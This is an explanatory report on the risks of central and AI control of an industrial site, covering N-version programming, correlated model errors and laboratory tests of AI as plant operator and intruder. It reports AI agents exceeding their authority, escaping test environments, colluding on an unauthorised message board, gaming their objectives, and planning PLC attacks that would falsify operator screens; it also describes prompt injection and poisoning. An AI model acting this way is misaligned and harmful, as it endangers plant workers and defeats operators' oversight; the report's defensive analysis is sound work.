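A central controller is in the same position as the compiler whenever it acts on requests from people with fewer permissions. Suppose a conveyor crew at the example site asks it to disconnect a breaker for maintenance but mistakenly gives the number of the breaker that feeds the main fan. The crew isn't permitted to open that breaker, but the controller is, so the breaker accepts the command as legitimate. If the controller had to pass on the crew's own permission with the request, the breaker's local controller could refuse it.

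Prompt injection is a version of this problem that affects AI agents built on large language models. These agents receive their owner's instructions and the documents they are working on as one stream of text. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM agents security duality* that the model has no built-in, verifiable way to tell which parts of the text have the authority to give orders. Suppose a conveyor's maintenance log contains an instruction to ignore fan alarms until the next shift. A human dispatcher would probably wonder who wrote it and why it was there. An agent may follow it and silence the alarms.

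A conventional controller doesn't have this weakness, because it reads a water level from a field that can only hold a number. Any text that a language-model agent reads might act as a command. If the agent also saves the log entry in long-term memory, the entry can affect decisions long after the crew has finished the job. Xu and colleagues report security analyses suggesting that the weakness may be inherent in how these models work. If so, owners should plan for some injections to succeed.

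If the agent is allowed to silence the alarm system, the system would accept its command to do so. An approval screen could reveal the problem by showing the operator which document prompted the action. Approval helps less when the agent writes the summary the operator reads, or when the operator checks a false reading against a screen that displays the same reading.

### An altered or faulty program

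The controller's own program may be wrong. An attacker might tamper with a software update, or a programmer might make a mistake that only matters when two units are out of service. The commands still come from the real controller over its usual connection, so local equipment would accept them as long as their values are within the allowed range.

Engineers can check conventional software for tampering by comparing the running program with an approved copy, but this does not detect mistakes already in that copy. A machine-learning model is harder to check because its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupt material in a model's training data or an agent's memory, can also leave ordinary performance almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few planted entries often produced the attacker's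 result but barely affected normal tasks, so an owner who tested such an agent only under normal conditions would probably accept it.

Models can also drift without an attacker, losing accuracy as the plant changes and their training data goes out of date. Suppose the example site's mine reaches a seam whose coal has 10 percent less heat per tonne. The two days of coal in stock would then last about 43 hours, but a model trained on the old coal would still predict 48. Comparing predicted with measured output would reveal this drift within a few shifts, but it might never reveal a poisoned model that behaves normally until a rare trigger appears. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend fixed performance and safety thresholds below which the plant goes back to non-AI control, which can limit the damage even if nobody understands the cause.

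### An agent that finds its own means

An AI agent can do harm even when nobody has stolen its identity, falsified its inputs or altered its program. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent achieves its literal objective in a way that defeats the purpose.

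In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the user had not explicitly approved these actions and the agent could not reverse them. This is a second-hand account of one incident on a website, so it is weak evidence about power stations. A later section covers laboratory tests in which agents also exceeded their authorised scope.

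At the example site, an agent told to keep generation steady might keep postponing the weekly test of the fan monitoring system because the test risks an interruption. Local equipment would not block this, because postponing a test involves no improper command. A manager who watched only generation would miss the problem, because generation would look excellent. A list of overdue tests, kept in a system the agent cannot edit, would reveal it. Asking the agent for an explanation is less reliable, since some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions, as the six agencies note.

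They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. The guidance is mainly about office IT and is based on expert judgement, not on a comparison of accident rates at plants with and without agents.

### Limiting what the controller may do

The same permissions make all of these failures dangerous, so reducing those permissions helps against all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The example site's controller needs to shed load when a generating unit fails. It doesn't need to shed the 8 MW that ventilation and pumping use, so the owner could limit its breaker control to the other 37 MW.

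That alone would not protect the fans, because the controller could still stop all three generating units. The owner could also limit it to stopping two, which would leave one 20 MW unit running, enough for the 8 MW of essential load. But if the controller then left the full 45 MW of load connected, that unit would overload and trip, blacking out the site. The site would therefore also need local relays that disconnect the conveyors and other non-essential load when the generators slow down. Each permission looks harmless alone, so least privilege has to account for the effect of combined commands on the whole plant.

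Saltzer and Schroeder recommend separation of privilege, which means requiring two keys, for dangerous actions that are sometimes necessary. For example, stopping the last generating unit might require both a command from the central controller and a key turned by an operator at the station. This works only if no single password gives access to both.

Separation of duty divides a job between people so that nobody can carry out and conceal a fraud alone. David Clark and David Wilson made it central to their 1987 account of commercial computer security. In a purchasing department, one person might order the goods, another record their arrival and a third authorise payment. At the example site, the controller could issue set points while a separate system recorded the results, and an engineer who changed the control program would need a colleague to install it.

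The Australian Signals Directorate applies this to AI by giving separate agents the roles of coordinating, reading and acting. It recommends approval by several agents for moderately risky actions, and by a human as well for high-stakes ones. However, the common-cause problem makes agents that run the same model a questionable safeguard, since text that misleads one may well mislead the others.

These limits reduce the benefits of central control. When a generating unit fails, for instance, the controller can't wait for a second person's approval before it sheds load. A sensible compromise is to let it disconnect conveyors without approval but require approval for actions that can wait, such as a planned shutdown. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend minimising any mechanism that all users share and depend on. This principle conflicts more directly with central control, because a central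 controller is such a mechanism.

### The case for one well-guarded controller

An owner could reasonably reply that separate controllers are often badly maintained. Keeping one security specialist on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four full-time people. Fifty plants doing this separately would need about 210 people, and most owners will never hire that many. One control centre could afford the specialists, install patches promptly and notice when the same suspicious login appears at several plants. The six agencies themselves recommend "centralised policy decision points", where one system checks whether each action by an agent is permitted, though this centralises only the checking of commands and not the power to give them.

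We can test the argument with invented numbers for the example site. Suppose an intruder has a 1 percent chance each year of taking over a single, well-guarded controller, and a 5 percent chance of taking over each of the three neglected unit controllers that could be used instead.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least one unit in a year | Chance of losing all three |
|---|---|---|
| One well-guarded controller | 1% | 1% |
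| Three neglected controllers, independent break-ins | 14% | 0.01% |
| Three neglected controllers, one shared password | 14% | 14% |

A single well-guarded controller has a lower chance of a total blackout than three neglected ones only if a break-in at one of the three leads to break-ins at the other two more than about 7 percent of the time. Similar software and a shared maintenance crew could easily push the figure above that.

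However, the comparison combines good protection with central command, and an owner can have one without the other. If the same specialists guarded three separate controllers and got each one's risk down to 1 percent, the break-even would rise from 7 percent to about a third. Central staff can monitor all the plants from data the plants send out, without being able to send commands back. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this one-way arrangement for AI systems. Central patching is harder to separate from command, because anyone who can install software on every controller can alter them all.

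Better guarding makes passwords harder to steal and programs harder to tamper with. It does less about false readings from a gauge deep in the mine, or about an agent that games its objective, because that agent is already inside the protected system. The case for a single controller is therefore strongest where it runs conventional software, local equipment limits its commands, and a total outage does little more harm than several small ones combined. At the example site a total outage stops the fans, so the owner would need either very good protection at the centre or a power supply for the fans that the controller cannot switch off.

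## Experiments on whether backup controllers fail independently

Two copies of one program contain the same bugs, so an owner who wants a better backup might hire two teams to write the program separately. Computer scientists call this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. All the versions receive the same inputs and vote on the answer. The usual reliability calculations for voting assume that the versions fail independently, which researchers can test.

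### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students in Virginia and California each write a program from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only once it had passed 200 random test inputs. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

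Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 702 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Californian versions failed on all of them. If that pair had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

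Most of the shared mistakes were subtle. Some programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle can be either zero or 180 degrees. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused either mistake.

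Majority voting among three versions would still have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19. Averaged over every possible choice of three versions, it would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million. In the beta-factor model, 37 out of 702 corresponds to a β of about 5 percent, the value used in the earlier worked examples.

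### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment for years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections and answers them. The main one was that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually, and that a disciplined process with more testing would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also cited a study of eight versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

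The critics pointed to their own six-version experiment, where only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson thought this was the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that anyone had tested that experiment's failures for independence. The critics' specification was also 64 pages long, compared with six for Knight and Leveson's, and dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

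Joseph also argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a program has failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. Who is right depends on the equipment and whether it can safely be stopped. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever they disagreed, since a stopped train is safe. A mine could stop its driverless trucks in the same way, but it can't safely stop its main fan.

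The best evidence against the critics is a NASA experiment in which Kelly took part. It tested 20 versions on 921,000 inputs and again found that they did not fail independently. A single version failed on about 0.6 percent of inputs and a trio on about 0.02 percent, a thirtyfold improvement. If the versions had failed independently and been equally reliable, the improvement would have been roughly 55-fold, so the shortfall was much smaller than in the first experiment. The size of the shortfall varies from one program to another.

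### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained shared failures with a simple model in which some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. The average of θ, weighted by how often each input occurs, is the chance p that a randomly chosen version fails. Two separately written versions both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

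P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicate.

Suppose two teams write a load-shedding program for the example site. In 99 percent of emergencies one generating unit fails and the readings are clear, and neither program gets these wrong. The other 1 percent are hard, for instance because a second unit fails while the program is still responding to the first, and each program has a one in ten chance of getting a hard emergency wrong. Then p is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times what it would be if the programs failed independently. If the first program has just failed, the emergency must be a hard one, so the chance that the second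 fails too is one in ten instead of one in a thousand.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

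For example, suppose the site's hard emergencies fall into two equal groups. The first team's method fails in 19 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second, while the second team's method fails in 1 percent of the first group and 19 percent of the second. Each program still fails in one emergency in a thousand.

| How the two programs relate | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.000001 |
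| Same method, same hard emergencies | 0.0001 |
| Different methods, mostly different hard emergencies | 0.000019 |
| Different methods, no hard emergencies in common | 0 |

Using different methods cut joint failures by a factor of five here, but the rate is still 19 times what it would be if the failures were independent. Getting below the independent rate would take two methods with almost no weaknesses in common.

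In the model, adding versions also makes a wrong majority vote more likely on any input that more than half of all programmers would fail on. Even without such inputs, adding versions can reduce failures slowly. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, which uses invented difficulty figures, it took 17 versions to get the failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently.

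*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistaken requirements. The review found no reports of catastrophic failures caused by software design faults in systems with diverse software. This is weak evidence for diversity, since well-made single programs might have done equally well.

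Identical copies can also do better than expected. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy kept the system running through 82 percent of software failures, because many bugs appear only when a computer is in a particular internal state, and the two computers were seldom in the same one. An owner who can't afford a second program can still get some protection this way, at least against accidents.

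### Diversity against intruders

The experiments so far concern accidental bugs. With an intruder, the question is whether the same attack works on both controllers. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) studied this question for operating systems in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, using reports from 1994 to 2011 in the US national database of software vulnerabilities. They counted how many vulnerabilities affected more than one of 11 operating systems from the Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD families. For most pairs the number was relatively low.

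If a group of four controllers can tolerate one compromised member and their operating systems share no vulnerabilities, an attacker would need to find two unknown vulnerabilities instead of one to defeat the group. The owner might patch the first before the attacker finds the second.

Garcia and colleagues treated a shared vulnerability as if one attack would work on every affected system. This probably overstates the overlap, since each system may need its own version of the attack. However, the vulnerability counts don't measure break-ins, because the database doesn't record how often attackers use each vulnerability. The data are also 15 years old.

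Gashi, Popov and Strigini did similar work on faults in four database servers: PostgreSQL, Interbase, Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server. According to a summary by Garcia and colleagues, a few bugs affected more than one server, and none caused more than two to fail together. This looks better than the result for the 27 student programs, though the two are hard to compare because bug reports cover only the failures that users notice and report. If the difference is real, perhaps it arises because companies that build whole products separately have less in common than students working from one specification.

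### Whether two AI models count as diverse

Cost was always a major obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people are experimenting with many versions again. An owner could also let one AI model run the plant and have a model from another company check its decisions. Both ideas work only to the extent that different models make different mistakes.

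Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models fail independently, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Data set | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
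|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The HELM baseline is one third because each question has three wrong options, and random guesses among them would match a third of the time. This is a low bar, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well. The reason for the agreement hardly matters to an owner, because if two controllers made the same wrong decision in 60 percent of the cases where both were wrong, an alarm that compared their decisions would miss those cases.

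Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who chose these two models would have had almost no diversity. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

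Agreement on wrong answers doesn't measure how often models are wrong at the same time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models failed independently and each got half the questions wrong, the chance of at least one such question would be about one in ten million. Some of the 160 may have a mistake in the answer key. The rest are extreme cases of Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs, for which no vote among these models can produce the right answer.

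Several papers measured how strongly different models' errors correlate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used small models' estimates of quantities, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) used answers from 17 models that read both images and text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' work.

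When N estimates have an average error correlation of ρ, their average is about as accurate as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent estimates. The last column of the table gives this number for three models. The formula is only a rough guide when answers are either right or wrong.

| Source of the correlation | Error correlation | Three are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters, cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.1–0.3 | 1.9–2.5 |
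| Different judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| Different model families, *Hidden Clones* | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| Different small models, *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Using a model from a different family reduces shared errors in some tests but not in others. In *Hidden Clones*, errors correlated at 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another family shared no fewer errors with the model whose work it reviewed. The biggest improvement came from pairing a reluctant model with a decisive one, but this result is only suggestive because it rests on six arrangements. Retraining the same model from a different random start helps even less. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a second judge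 made this way was worth only 0.11 of an extra independent judge.

Majority voting can even do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of a single model, because the researchers knew which one was best only after marking the test.

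### From test questions to AI controllers

Nobody ran these tests on a working power station or mine. Answering a legal question is very different from shedding load, and the correlations vary too much between tasks for any of them to serve as a β for AI controllers. Still, the results make independence a bad default assumption. An owner who wants credit for a second AI model should have to show that the two models make different mistakes in the plant's own emergencies, which a contract with a second supplier doesn't show.

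Littlewood and Miller's model suggests that a conventional program with fixed rules would be a better backup for an AI model than a second AI model, because conventional programs and AI models work so differently. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested such a pair.

The studies measured accidental errors, but an attacker can look for the hard inputs and supply them on purpose. In the load-shedding example, two programs written by the same method both fail in one emergency in 10,000. If an attacker can make every emergency a hard one, both fail in one in 100. With the partly different methods, both would fail in about one in 500. Deliberate diversity is therefore worth having against attackers too, provided that the two methods have trouble with different inputs.

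The example site could check this by running 100,000 simulated emergencies through both programs. It would expect about ten joint failures if the programs shared the same hard cases, and probably none if they were independent. A test of that size can't support much stronger claims. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. By the figures in Littlewood and colleagues, testers need about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a safety system fails even as rarely as once in 10,000 demands.

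## Laboratory tests of AI as plant operator and as intruder

To test whether an AI model could run a power station or break into one, researchers connect it to real or simulated control equipment and let it act. They can't learn this from test questions, although they can use those to find out whether two models make the same mistakes. The tests described here were small-scale, and each gave the model only one of the two roles.

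### A language model in charge of two heaters

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested a control system made up of several language-model agents. One agent proposes an action, such as a change in heater power. A simulation calculates what would happen, and another agent checks the result against fixed limits. If the proposal fails, a further agent explains what was wrong and asks for a better one. If no proposal passes after a set number of attempts, the system is designed to hand control to a cautious fallback program or a human operator.

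The system's first test was a puzzle about recovering from faults. Each imaginary plant had between 4 and 25 operating states and a list of permitted moves between them, and the model had to find a route from a faulty state back to normal operation. Across 180 randomly generated plants, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five corrections. The checking step helped, because GPT-4o's first attempt was valid only 80 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the size of the plant. A small open model from Meta did much worse, finding a valid route 30 percent of the time on the largest plants, even with corrections.

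A perfect score on 180 puzzles can't rule out a failure rate slightly below one in 60, because a model that failed one time in 60 would still solve all 180 about 5 percent of the time. The result shows that a language model can follow a plant's rules when something checks its work. But an ordinary search algorithm also solves this kind of puzzle exactly, so the result doesn't show that a language model is the best tool.

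In the other task, which used real equipment, the model had to hold the average temperature of two small electric heaters at a target while a fan constantly cooled one of them to imitate a fault. Vyas and Mercangöz compared it with a PID controller, which uses a simple formula to correct for the size, duration and rate of change of an error. On the real heaters, the average error was 1.03 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with PID. On simulated heaters, it was 0.62 with GPT-3.5 and 0.21 with PID. Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar, which is fair for the real heaters, but the model's error was about three times as large in simulation.

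Speed was a bigger problem. On the real heaters, the model took 34 seconds on average to decide, and once took 73. While it did, the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the temperatures in its calculation went out of date and the system rejected more of its proposals than in the simulation, where the heaters waited for the model. A power station can't wait, because when one of the example site's generating units fails, the other two are overloaded and start to slow down at once. A model that needs half a minute could plan the next hour's generation but could not shed load in time. Newer models may be faster and more accurate than the older ones tested.

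The models also made mistakes in basic physics. One gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and another ignored heat losses. In one comparison, the predicted temperature was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. The checking agents looked at the average temperature and the power limits, so they could accept a command that overheated one heater as long as the average moved towards the target. A check on the example site's total generation would likewise accept a plan that overloaded one unit and left the other two idle.

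The fallback of handing over to a person remains untested. When the model ran out of attempts, the system instead used its last route in the puzzle and the best available command for the heaters. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that their equipment was small and slow and that they tracked only one target at a time. They suggest that language models should begin as advisers to plant operators, with no direct control of anything critical. *When control meets large language models*, a survey of the wider field by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), also describes the models as an addition to human engineers, not a replacement. ABB, which sells industrial control systems, funds the laboratory where Vyas and Mercangöz work, though they declare no competing interests and have published their code.

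### Attack plans

In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos published a test of whether AI models could plan attacks on water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the company ran 16,980 tests on ten models. Most of these covered single decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan, and 576 were simulated runs. The best three models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, the best foreign one did so in 36.2 percent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 percent.

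Yeni Şafak describes the three winners as top commercial models, but Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) reports that the three models Frenos considered most advanced in general ability scored between 17.9 and 31.9 percent. If both accounts are right, general ability did not predict these scores well, perhaps because the most advanced models refused more of the requests. Frenos did not name any of the models, so this is hard to check.

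A high score for planning doesn't mean that the attack would work. Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access that they did not have. Frenos stressed that it had not shown AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. In September 2026, another security company, Forescout, tested the narrower skill of adapting a known attack on one PLC to another device. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Forescout's researchers did this with Anthropic's model Claude, but found that significant hurdles remained to doing it without human guidance.

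The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no security products to sell, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. One test required a 32-step attack on a company's office network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power the models used while working, with no sign of levelling off. If ten times as much computing gains an attacker one extra step, a hundred times as much gains two. A test that allows little computing may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

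### From a network connection to physical harm

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the best-documented of these tests, measured how often an attack gets from the network to the physical process. The researchers connected commercial PLCs from four manufacturers to simulated tanks and heating systems, so no physical tank or heater could be damaged. In each run, an AI agent started with network access to one PLC. The researchers gave it a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank too full for 30 seconds, but did not tell it how to communicate with the PLC or which of the PLC's stored values controlled the process.

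The agent had up to 100 actions and one hour per run. Five models each made three attempts at every combination of four PLCs and four processes, 240 runs in total. Separate recordings of the network and the process determined how far each run got, regardless of what the agent claimed.

| Stage reached | Runs, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's control service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
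| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Achieved the full harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

Just under a third of the runs succeeded, and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 accounted for half of the successes. It succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, compared with 15 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and between five and nine for each of the other three models. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once in all 16 combinations, but all three times in only nine. A model with this level of consistency could be a serious threat as an intruder and still be a poor plant operator, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, while an operator would need to succeed every time.

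Most of the failures happened at two points. In 98 runs the agent never read data from the PLC, and nearly all of these involved two of the four PLCs. In another 62 runs it changed a relevant value but couldn't keep the process in the harmful condition, because the PLC's control program or protective logic counteracted the change. In the hardest process, the agent had to overfill one of four connected tanks while keeping another about half full. Of the runs that changed a relevant value, only 11 of 33 succeeded on this process, compared with 25 of 34 on a single tank.

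A central controller removes much of the difficulty at both points. It already has working connections to every PLC, so an intruder who takes it over does not need to learn four manufacturers' protocols. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar setup, giving the agents a simulated PLC with one common protocol for all four processes. The agents changed a relevant value in all 60 of those runs, compared with 57 percent of the runs on real PLCs.

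A central controller also collects detailed measurements from the whole plant. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with more information about the process in 90 runs on the two easier PLCs, and successes rose from 38 to 57. The resulting 63 percent success rate was twice the overall rate in the main test, even though these runs left out the easiest process. The comparison is inexact, but it suggests that easy access and detailed data together help an attacker considerably. Zhou and colleagues recommend that operators who can see detailed data shouldn't automatically be allowed to change values.

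The successful runs also revealed gaps in the protective logic. The single tank's protection acted at 90 percent full, but the harmful range began at 85 percent. In another process, protection against a high water level left the heater running, so the agent could keep the tank both too full and too hot. Real plants often have separate safety systems, which this test did not include. But those systems also need limits that match the danger, including limits on combinations of readings that are acceptable individually but dangerous together.

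Each run involved a single PLC that the researchers had deliberately left open to changes, and nobody was there to monitor the process and intervene. Zhou and colleagues did not test the defences they recommend. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models and conditions, but they don't give the chance that an attack on a real plant would succeed.

### One gateway with fourteen open connections

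Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, tested AI models as attackers against a whole network. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, contained a mock factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real PLCs, a SCADA system, a motor and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the models achieved all eight of the company's attack objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

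According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), human operators gave the models the network's boundaries and some general directions. The models also had to stop for human approval before exploiting any weakness or causing any physical movement. A real attacker could approve every step or let the model continue without asking, but the test doesn't show how reliably the models would have worked unsupervised.

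In the finding most relevant to central control, a model discovered that the factory's SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to fourteen devices in both production areas, including every PLC the model had identified. The gateway is the computer that passes readings and commands between the operators' screens and the equipment, and it stays logged in to the equipment to do this. Whoever controlled the gateway could therefore send commands to all fourteen devices without breaking into any of them. Strong passwords on the individual PLCs would not have helped, because the gateway had already logged in.

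The same gateway supplied the operators' screens. The model noted that it could send real commands to the PLCs while making the screens show something false. During the test, it first changed a version of the screen that nobody was using, then took over a control-room display. But as Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out, the model only inferred that it could deceive operators with false readings. Nobody tested whether they would fool an operator.

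A gateway like this at the example site would connect to the generating units, conveyors, fans and pumps. An intruder who matched the 16-minute run could stop all three units, and evacuation of the mine would begin 15 minutes after the fans stopped. That would be about half an hour after the first breach, perhaps before a security specialist could reach the site at night.

The owner could reduce this danger by using separate gateways for the mine and the station, with different passwords and no way to log in to one from the other. A break-in at the mine's gateway would then not reach the generators. Least privilege also applies to each connection, so the gateway could read the fan's pressure and bearing temperature without permission to stop the fan.

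Firewalls, network segmentation and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions, and some of their activity triggered warnings. One PLC initially rejected a stop command. In another run, a local setting on the equipment prevented the model from starting a motor remotely. The models often got around these obstacles by changing methods or finding another route, so the defences mainly delayed them. Ranking the defences would require repeating the test with each one removed in turn.

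The local setting is promising for equipment that has to keep running, but it would need adapting. A setting that blocks remote starting would protect people from a machine that moves unexpectedly, but on the example site's main fan it could make things worse by delaying a restart. The fan needs a setting that lets the control room start it but not stop it.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the Chantilly laboratory alongside its security monitoring services, and ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* describes the company's AI-based defence products. The company chose the network and the objectives and did not name the models, and Eurasia Review notes that the results need independent replication. The results may still be correct, and the scenario is realistic in at least one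 respect. The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's ordinary commands, and default passwords were also a weakness at the Polish wind and solar farms.

Defenders can also use this speed. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built an AI system called ALOHA that reconstructs attacks so that engineers can prepare for them. PNNL (2026) reports that ALOHA helped the researchers work through an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant in three hours, where most systems would take weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says the researchers used Claude for this work. Both organisations are describing their own products, but an owner could try the method on a simulation of the plant without risking the equipment.

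### Agents that exceeded their authority

In the intrusion tests above, people told the AI models what to attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network.

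An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was published in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. Anthropic disclosed similar problems the same month. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April.

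These cases are relevant to AI plant controllers because the agents started with legitimate access to a test environment and, with no outsider involved, went further than anyone had permitted. An AI controller might also be scored, for example on the amount of electricity generated. If it investigated its scoring as OpenAI's agents did, that could lead to specification gaming.

Communication between agents could also undermine backup control. Suppose the example site's owner uses one AI controller to run the plant and another to check it. If the two can exchange messages outside the approved channels, they are no longer independent, and the first may persuade the second to accept a bad command. The owner would need to enforce the separation with network equipment that neither controller can change, and test it, because OpenAI's agents communicated despite an "isolated" label.

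These cases are good evidence that agents can exceed their authority, so it is unwise to rely on an agent's instructions as the only limit on what it does. But they do not show how an AI controller would behave in a power station. The companies were testing hacking ability, so the agents had both the tools and the instructions to break into computers. A controller that dispatches generating units would have a different task, and its owner could limit it to a short list of commands. The cases also don't provide a failure rate, which would require knowing how many similar tests ended without trouble.

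### Combining the operator and the intruder

Nobody attacked the language model that ran the heaters, and the intruders in PLCBench and at Booz Allen faced conventional controllers, so none of these tests involved an attack on an AI controller running a plant. They don't show whether such a controller would detect false readings sooner than a conventional program, or how often prompt injection, through a maintenance log for example, would make it issue a dangerous command. They also don't show how well human operators would take over after the AI had handled everything for months.

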